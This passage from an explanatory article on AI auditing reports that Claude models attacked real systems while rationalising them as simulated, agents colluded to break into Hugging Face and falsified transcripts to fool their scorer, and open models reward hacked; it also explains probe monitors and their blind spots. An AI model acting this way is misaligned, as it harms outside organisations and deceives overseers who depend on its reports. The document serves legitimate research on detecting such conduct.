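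The averages also hide differences between behaviours. Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor that stages long conversations, lowered the agent's overall success rate to 30.9%. Yet the agent detected a model's excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 audits with the transcripts, compared with 17 of 64 with chat alone. The transcripts cut its successes at finding a hidden concern with animal welfare from 60 to 37. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of flaw to expect would do better with several tools than with only the one that has the highest average.

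### Why a good tool may not help the agent

Full audits take a lot of resources, so Sheshadri and colleagues first tuned their tools on 12 of the models with a less demanding test, which checked whether a tool's output contained useful information about the hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test did not improve the agent's audits. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it. The agent may hardly use the tool, fail to distinguish useful output from noise, or see the right evidence but still guess wrong.

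These losses multiply. Suppose a tool's output always contains a clue to the flaw, but the agent consults the tool in 70% of audits, notices the clue in 60% of those, and draws the right conclusion from it 70% of the time:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7 ≈ 29%

Even a tool that always works on its own would then lead the agent to the flaw in fewer than a third of audits. The tool could even hinder the audit, because an agent that spends its limited budget on puzzling lists of features has less left for questioning the model.

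The results therefore show how well one fairly small model used the tools. A stronger agent or an experienced person might learn more from the same activations. In Anthropic's own test, for instance, natural language autoencoders did help agents find a hidden flaw, though that test used only one flawed model. A company that wants to rely on a tool should measure how often its own auditors succeed with it, and not just whether the tool's output contains the answer.

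### When the model's own explanation is false

A tool that raises auditors' success rate may only reveal flaws that the model would have described if asked in the right way. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder in *Pando*. They designed their experiment so that they could control how truthfully a model explains itself.

Researchers trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. Each input listed ten facts, and the rule depended on one to four of them. In one scenario, the model had to decide whether to violate a safety policy, and its real rule might depend on the level of oversight, whether logging was switched on and the estimated risk. A third of the models learned to state their real rule as the reason for each answer. Another third learned no explanations. The rest learned to give a false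 explanation based on other facts, such as whether the user had authorisation.

An AI agent then saw a model's answers to ten random inputs, plus the output of at most one tool for those inputs. It had to work out the rule and predict the answers to 90 more. Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much any tool can help:

0 ≤ best accuracy with the tool − best accuracy without it ≤ √(I/2)

Here I is the information the tool's output adds about a new answer for someone who already has the new input, the ten examples and the model's explanation. It is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If the explanation already reveals the rule, I is zero and no tool can improve on it. If I is 0.005, the gain from the tool is at most five percentage points.

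The results fit this reasoning. When models explained themselves truthfully, no interpretability tool helped the agent more than starting the model's reply with "yes, because" or "no, because" and reading the rest. When the explanation was false or missing, methods based on gradients improved accuracy by three to five percentage points. A gradient measures how much a slight change in the model's representation of one fact would shift its score for "yes" over "no". If the gradient is 2 for the applicant's postcode and 0.1 for their income, the postcode probably matters more to the decision. Relevance patching, a refined gradient method, gave the largest gains. Sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

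Zhong and colleagues found a likely reason for the difference. The outputs of the less successful tools mostly reflected which facts were in the input and their values. A model deciding whether to buy a car represents the car's colour because the colour was in the input, even if it doesn't affect the decision. Gradients instead identified the facts that changed the answer.

The failure of circuit tracing and autoencoders is discouraging because the conditions were easy. The rules were short, the input listed every fact, and the model was small enough for the available tools. The autoencoders may have failed because they came from a public collection built for the original Gemma and could have missed whatever the extra training changed. But an automated search that ran 78 experiments in about 25 hours also found only modest improvements on the gradient methods.

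Outside the experiment, an auditor with access to the model could edit one fact at a time, which gives stronger evidence than a gradient. Gradients are more useful when there are too many possibilities to try one by one, because one extra pass through the network gives a value for every part of the input. The auditor can then test the most suspicious parts first.

### How planted flaws can mislead

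A tool that finds planted flaws may still fail on natural ones. The training that plants a flaw usually covers a narrow subject and can leave traces that ordinary training would not. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Minder and colleagues, which showed that simple interpretability methods can recover the training material of some models trained on synthetic documents.

Training on 40,000 documents about the same behaviour may push the model's activations in the same direction, even on unrelated text. Averaging the difference between the trained and original models' activations over many texts would then reveal that direction, because differences specific to each text tend to cancel out. A flaw that arose as a side effect of training on millions of varied tasks would be mixed with thousands of other changes. Nanda had a similar worry about the J-lens readings that exposed a planted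 interest in reward models.

AuditBench shows how much the training method matters, because the same 14 behaviours appear in every version. With scaffolded text completion, auditors found the behaviour in 86.6% of audits of document-trained models with the milder secrecy training, and in 82.6% with the stronger. The tool's overall success rate was 58.0%, which implies a rate of only about 31% on models trained on conversations. The tool would have looked much more effective if AuditBench had included only document-trained models. Audits also succeed less often when someone has instructed the model to deceive the auditors.

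The scoring is generous as well. Every model in AuditBench has one planted behaviour, which its creators can describe in a sentence. The agent gets ten guesses and isn't penalised for wrong ones. It would still produce ten guesses for a model with no flaw, and someone would have to investigate them all. A flaw that wasn't planted might also have no short description, and then no single guess would capture it.

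### What interpretability added after Claude's attacks

Studying real incidents avoids the problem of artificial flaws, but auditors have no known correct answer to check their findings against. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during hacking exercises. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but setup mistakes had left them connected.

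Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5. To solve its exercise, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public site that most Python software is installed from. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, all of them apparently scanners run by security companies. One scanner leaked its login details, and the model used them to enter that company's live database. Throughout, the model's written reasoning mostly described the internet as a simulation. In July, Anthropic accepted this and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September, Anthropic thought the model had been interpreting the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

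Anthropic reached this view mainly without looking inside the model. It showed other copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence separately, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. In its original reasoning, the model had clearly reached that conclusion in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. Researchers also replayed the moment before the model committed to uploading the package. When they added signs that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model's reasoning mentioned this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead with the upload in about 45% of replays with or without those signs. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

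These experiments leave open whether the model believed its own story, and activations could help answer that. Anthropic examined them with natural language autoencoders and the template lens. In 234 of the model's actions, the written reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated. For 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's descriptions indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did. The template lens showed elevated words of doubt, such as "probably", at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control.

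Anthropic calls this weak evidence, and that seems right. The difference on the template lens is small. Mythos 5 had also been reading genuine web addresses and payment pages, so a description might contain the word "real" because the material looked real, even if the model had not concluded that it was. It would help to know how often the same tool produces such descriptions when a model works in an equally realistic simulation.

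Another of Anthropic's findings has a similar weakness. In 2,430 answers to follow-up questions, Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. For 103 (4%), repeated descriptions of the activations mentioned rationalisation, for example "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the descriptions may only summarise the text.

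In another incident, an unreleased research model broke into third-party systems. In many later answers, it said it would not attack real targets but carried on with its task, usually arguing that these targets were simulated. The signs of rationalisation appeared in 10 of 210 such answers, and never reliably in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. This comparison helps a little but doesn't rule out the innocent reading, because an answer in which the model stops contains no argument for continuing. Apart from one point in the original transcript, the tools found no sign that this model was hiding doubts in its reasoning.

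For Claude Opus 4.7, the researchers could identify a likely cause by editing the transcript. The model had recognised that its target was a real company but openly stated its assumption that the exercise covered it, so the researchers could test this belief by changing the text. When they replayed the incident, the model took some action against the company about 69% of the time. A notice on the company's system that access was forbidden reduced this to about 23%, mostly harmless reading, and an explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. Evidence that the company was real made no difference.

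When Anthropic assembled its evidence, it trusted the written reasoning and the answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This is surprising, because the written reasoning was itself in doubt. One of Anthropic's monitors, which read such reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. But interpretability tools are not yet more reliable, since their output often includes made-up details.

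In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic had already reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware of transgressing as it did so. Even so, Anthropic says its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. The company had never tested the model on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and couldn't be solved within the permitted scope. Auditors who read activations face the same limit, because they can record activations only in situations they think to test.

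### Judging an incident without knowing what the model believed

Mythos 5 also attacked outsiders during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

The institute's researchers, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the test as a simulation and studied the model's actions, its reasoning and its answers to questions about the scope of its task. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks with invalid arguments that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

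Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. On this view, an auditor can conclude that something is wrong without establishing what the model believed. The belief still matters for the remedy, since a developer would train a model differently if it mistakenly believed it was in a simulation than if it knew it wasn't and misbehaved anyway.

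### The Hugging Face investigation

Outside investigators had no readings of activations when they examined the largest incident of the year. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, communicated on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them.

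Two people from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. Their two main sources were a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' full written reasoning. They could not run the research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers had no access either.

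James Henry, who writes about AI on a personal blog, searched METR's report for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. In *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026), Henry says OpenAI's report on the incident does not contain them either. OpenAI may have looked at activations without publishing the results, but METR's account of its evidence confirms that METR based its conclusions on text.

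The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, so they researched ways to falsify them. METR estimates that about 7% of the transcripts contained commands disguised as other commands. Every case it found was a small, obvious experiment, but it couldn't rule out better attempts. The transcripts also often ran to millions of tokens each, so the investigators had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used for about 5% of the agents. Sol tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and METR could not be sure that it always reported honestly.

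Henry argues that evidence from the agents' activations would not have depended on what they chose to write, which is a good reason to want activations when agents are tampering with their records. But in this case the agents were unusually candid in their written reasoning. They recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and explained why they were joining anyway, so METR could learn a great deal about their motives from the text. Activations would probably have added more to the Mythos 5 investigation, where the main question was whether the reasoning was sincere.

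Investigators can recover activations that nobody recorded while the agent was running. If the developer keeps the model, investigators can feed it a transcript and compute the activations again, since these depend only on the weights and the text, apart from small rounding differences. But this requires the exact text that the agent read and wrote. Most of METR's transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' workspaces had been reset. Any part that an agent had falsified would also give misleading activations.

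## Reading every decision at scale

METR's investigators had only about 1,300 transcripts, yet they left much of the reading to a language model. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that Anthropic's investigation of its own cybersecurity incidents involved 481 million. A check that runs on every decision has to be automatic and use very little compute. Of the tools that read activations, the probe uses the least. It is a small classifier of the kind that beat sparse autoencoders in DeepMind's test on harmful intent. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have built probes to screen their users' requests for dangerous content.

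### How a probe works and what it costs

Like the one in DeepMind's test, a linear probe computes a score s, which is a weighted sum of the numbers x in an activation, with weights w, plus a constant. The logistic function then turns the score into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 3 gives 0.95, and a score of −3 gives 0.05. The operator chooses a threshold, and the probe raises an alarm whenever the probability is above it.

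Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe the usual recipe. Researchers collect examples, label each one (y = 1 for harmful, y = 0 for harmless), record the model's activations at one layer, and fit the weights. Training can adjust the weights after each example like this:

w → w + η(y − p)x

Here η is a small step size. If the probe gives a harmful request a probability of only 0.2, training adds 0.8η times the request's activation to the probe's weights, so similar activations will score higher next time. For a harmless request with the same probability, training subtracts 0.2η times its activation. After many passes through the examples, the probe's weights settle on the direction that best separates the two groups, while the language model stays unchanged.

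For an activation of 5,000 numbers, the probe performs 5,000 multiplications and about as many additions, or about 10,000 operations. A model with 30 billion parameters performs about two operations per parameter for each token, or about 60 billion. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds only about one six-millionth to the computation needed to run the model.

A second language model that reads the same text has to process it from scratch. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares a small model of 4 billion parameters with a probe that reads 46 layers of a larger model at once. The small model needs about 8 billion operations per token, while even this elaborate probe needs 377,000, about 20,000 times fewer.

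### One verdict for a long text

A probe can score every token, but the operator usually wants one verdict on the whole text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that how a probe combines these scores can decide whether it works at all. They built probes at Google DeepMind to detect when users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks, and the company has since deployed probes based on this work in its products.

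The simplest method is to average the scores. Suppose a harmful request of 100 tokens scores 6 per token but is inside 900,000 tokens of harmless code that score −3. The average is −2.999, so the probe misses the attack. Taking the highest score instead would catch it, but a long text gives the probe many chances to raise a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million gets a very high score, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens has about a 59% chance of containing at least one such token.

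Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts of about this length. Their preferred design takes a weighted average over every run of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest of these averages, so a single odd token has less influence.

| Detector | Attacks in long prompts missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Attacks rewritten as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|
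| Linear probe, average score | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Probe using its highest-scoring tokens | 0% | 44.0% | 3.9% |
| Preferred probe, ten-token averages | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a reader | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

The linear probe missed only 13.7% of attacks in short prompts, so a company that tested it only on those would have had no warning that it fails on long ones. Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much. As the last column shows, the preferred probe still missed more than two in five attacks when another model disguised them as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text itself, missed a fifth.

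Anthropic needs a verdict even sooner, because it wants to stop a harmful answer while the model is still writing it. The training labels complicate this because each one covers a whole conversation. Two conversations may begin with the same harmless chemistry question, but only one turns to weapons and is labeled "harmful". Ordinary training would then teach the probe that the shared opening is as likely to be harmful as not.

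Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each position in a conversation a weight proportional to e^s, where s is the probe's score there. A position that scores 3 counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −3, so the probe can score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. A high score in a harmless conversation brings a heavy penalty. They also average the scores over 16 tokens during training. Each change helped on its own, and the two together worked best.

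### False alarms and second checks

Serious misconduct is rare, so even an accurate probe produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a lender's AI makes 10 million decisions, of which 100 are seriously wrong. A probe flags 90% of the bad decisions and 0.1% of the good ones. A slower, more expensive check then examines every flagged decision and keeps the flag on 90% of the bad ones and 1% of the good ones.

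| | Bad decisions | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged by the probe | 90 | about 10,000 |
| Still flagged after the second check | 81 | about 100 |

Fewer than 1% of the probe's alarms are correct, so reviewers would have to read 10,000 files to find 90 bad decisions. After the second check, about 45% of the remaining alarms are correct, and a small team could review all 181 in a few days. The second check uses more resources, but it examines only one decision in a thousand. Together, the two checks miss 19 bad decisions, and nothing flags these for further review.

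The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. DeepMind's preferred probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, which would mean about 70,000 false alarms in this example. When setting their thresholds, Kramár and colleagues therefore counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack. They gave the least weight to false alarms on harmless questions that closely resemble attacks.

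Anthropic's system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the same two stages. A probe monitors every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained to recognise dangerous requests, chiefly about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The final score combines both:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Anthropic tried this on real traffic in December 2025. The probe forwarded about 5.5% of it, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The system used about one-fortieth of the computation of a single classifier run on all traffic. Testers then spent about 1,700 hours trying to break the system. In 198,000 attempts, they found one serious weakness and no method that got the model to answer all eight of the test's dangerous questions in substantial detail.

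The two stages also make fairly independent mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less with an external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. These results are a good reason to read activations even when a company can afford to have another model read the text.

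DeepMind tested a slightly different arrangement, in which the probe decides the clear cases alone and Gemini 2.5 Flash reads only the rest. Passing about 8% of the prompts to Flash gave fewer weighted errors than either detector alone, and some settings beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. But the margins of error overlapped, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the company's internal monitoring, which starts with activation probes, followed by AI reviewers and then people.

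Goodfire reports that monitors it announced in October 2026 caught 93% of malicious hacking sessions on the open model Kimi K3 for about $185 per million exchanges, compared with $200,000 for review by a language model. At those prices, screening the 10 million decisions in the example would cost $1,850, and having a language model check the 10,090 flagged ones would add about $2,020. Having the language model read all 10 million would cost $2 million. An auditor comparing these monitors with others would also need their false-alarm rate at the setting that catches 93%.

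### Probes that watch agents

Most of these systems look for harmful requests from users. An auditor also wants to detect misconduct by the model, such as reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the test it is scored on without doing the task. In September 2026, Goodfire studied reward hacking in three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, and found it in 50–96% of runs on three sets of agent tasks. These figures depend on a broad definition, which also counts copying a remembered solution when the model was told to solve the problem itself.

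To find an internal sign of this behaviour, Goodfire's researchers wrote simple examples of code and compared the model's average activations:

v = average activation on cheating examples − average activation on honest examples

They then looked for ordinary internet text whose activations pointed most strongly in the direction v. One passage was about manufacturers who design computers to score well on speed tests rather than to be fast. Another described an image-processing program that cheated by hiding information it would need later. Neither closely resembles the training examples, so v probably represents something like gaming a measure rather than a quirk of the code.

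Goodfire's conclusion that models "know" when they are reward hacking goes further than this evidence. A model could represent cheating because the task resembles cases of cheating, or because the representation helps it avoid cheating. The practical results matter more to an auditor. Goodfire reports that its probes caught cases that chain-of-thought monitors missed, and that they worked well beyond their training data.

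False alarms would also make up a much smaller share of all alarms here. If 700 of 1,000 training runs involve reward hacking, a probe that catches 90% of those runs and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would raise 630 correct alarms and 15 false ones. Developers could use the alarms, without checking each one, to pause a run or to find the impossible tasks that encourage cheating.

In finance, a single action by an agent can be costly and hard to undo. In *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), Hariom Tatsat and Ariye Shater of the British bank Barclays describe a monitor that reads an agent's activations just before it acts. Using two open models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, they average the activations over the last 32 tokens before each action, convert them into sparse autoencoder features at several layers, and train two probes on those features. One probe estimates whether the next step requires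 an outside tool, such as a market data service, and the other estimates whether the tool call carries low, medium or high risk.

A bank's system could pause the agent for review if the first probe indicates that a tool is needed but the agent is about to answer from memory. If the second probe indicates high risk, the system could require a person's approval before the agent acts.

Tatsat and Shater found, as DeepMind had, that probes on raw activations predict better than probes on features. They chose features anyway, because a bank has to investigate and document its alarms, and a short list of labelled features is more useful to an investigator than one unexplained score. They tested which features mattered by setting them to zero and running the probe again. This test shows why the probe raised an alarm, but they caution that it doesn't show why the agent chose the action, since it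 never changes the agent's own computation.

The risk probe was the less reliable of the two. Its labels come from keyword lists that sort actions by type. Looking something up is usually labeled low risk, while logging in or sending a message outside the company is labeled high risk. An agent that logs in with a stolen token could therefore get the same label as one that logs in with its own password. Such a probe can flag consequential actions, but it can't learn from these labels which of them are wrong.

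### What a probe can miss

A probe needs labelled examples. These are easy to collect for some properties, such as whether a text contains personal data, which Goodfire's *Rakuten SAE probes for PII detection* covers. They are much harder to collect for unfair loan refusals, where experts may disagree about the labels, and impossible to collect for a flaw that nobody has imagined. A lender could run 50 probes on every decision with less than a thousandth of a percent of the compute the model uses, but would still miss any problem the probes weren't trained to detect.

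Probes can also learn a shortcut that works on the training data. *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes* describes probes meant to recognise conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. They flagged the sentence "I took my food delivery via the emergency exit", apparently because of the word "emergency", and gave lower scores to jokes about serious subjects. The probes were still useful as a low-compute filter before a language model, and the combination did better than either alone.

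Some of what a probe detects may also be visible in the text. An agent that is about to change a password has usually just read the word "password", which a keyword search could also find. *Rogue AI agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises this concern about probes for risky tool use and leaves open whether they catch failures that existing monitors miss. The fairest test is to compare the probe with a monitor that reads the same text, as Anthropic and DeepMind did.

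Probes that look for a conflict between what a model says and what it is really trying to do can also fail when the model is sincere. Haralambiev (2026) points out in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that a model which believes its harmful behaviour is right has no such conflict to detect. Haralambiev also proves that if the conditions that trigger the behaviour are complicated enough to look random, no probe that runs in a practical amount of time can do much better than guessing. This is a worst case that real models may never reach. But if Claude Mythos 5 had convinced itself that its targets were simulated, a probe for awareness of wrongdoing might have missed a real attack. A probe for attacks on outside systems would have been better, because it doesn't depend on what the model thinks of its own conduct.

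Even a correct alarm doesn't explain why the model made its decision. Bau Lab's *Tutorial*, part of a course on interpretability, warns that a successful probe shows that a layer contains some information, but not that the model uses it. A probe might detect an applicant's ethnicity in every loan application, including those where ethnicity didn't affect the decision.

### What the law requires for one decision

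European and US law both give people some right to know why a computer turned them down. These laws concern audits that explain individual decisions, and they contain little about activations.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people ask for an explanation of certain decisions for which an organisation relied on a high-risk AI system, such as one that assesses creditworthiness or job applicants. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects, and the person must believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date, but EU negotiators agreed in 2026 to postpone the main rules for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. Because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, people may be unable to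 rely on it before then.

An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation, already entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind fully automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in a case involving the credit assessor Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her creditworthiness too low. The court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her personal data into that result. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but the court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent changes in her personal data would have led to a different result.

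A lender can produce that kind of explanation without reading activations, by rerunning the application with a higher income or fewer debts and recording when the refusal becomes an approval. A list of the 300 neurons that contributed most to the refusal would be closer to the formula the court considered inadequate, unless someone turned it into a few understandable reasons.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to send an adverse-action notice when they refuse credit. The notice must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, lenders can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary says the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. It also says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant,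 and that the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

A probe's output, such as a 97% probability that a refusal was unfair, would satisfy none of these rules. It doesn't identify any factor in the application or show what would have changed the result. A language model's own explanation might look much more suitable, but it would still break the American rule if it gave a clear but false reason, such as "insufficient income" when the applicant's postcode caused the refusal.

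A lender could use probes to decide which notices to check. A probe for ethnicity or neighbourhood might flag 10,000 of the lender's refusals, and a program could rerun each application with a different surname or postcode. Any refusal that turned into an approval would need a new decision, and the rerun would also show which factor the original notice had left out.
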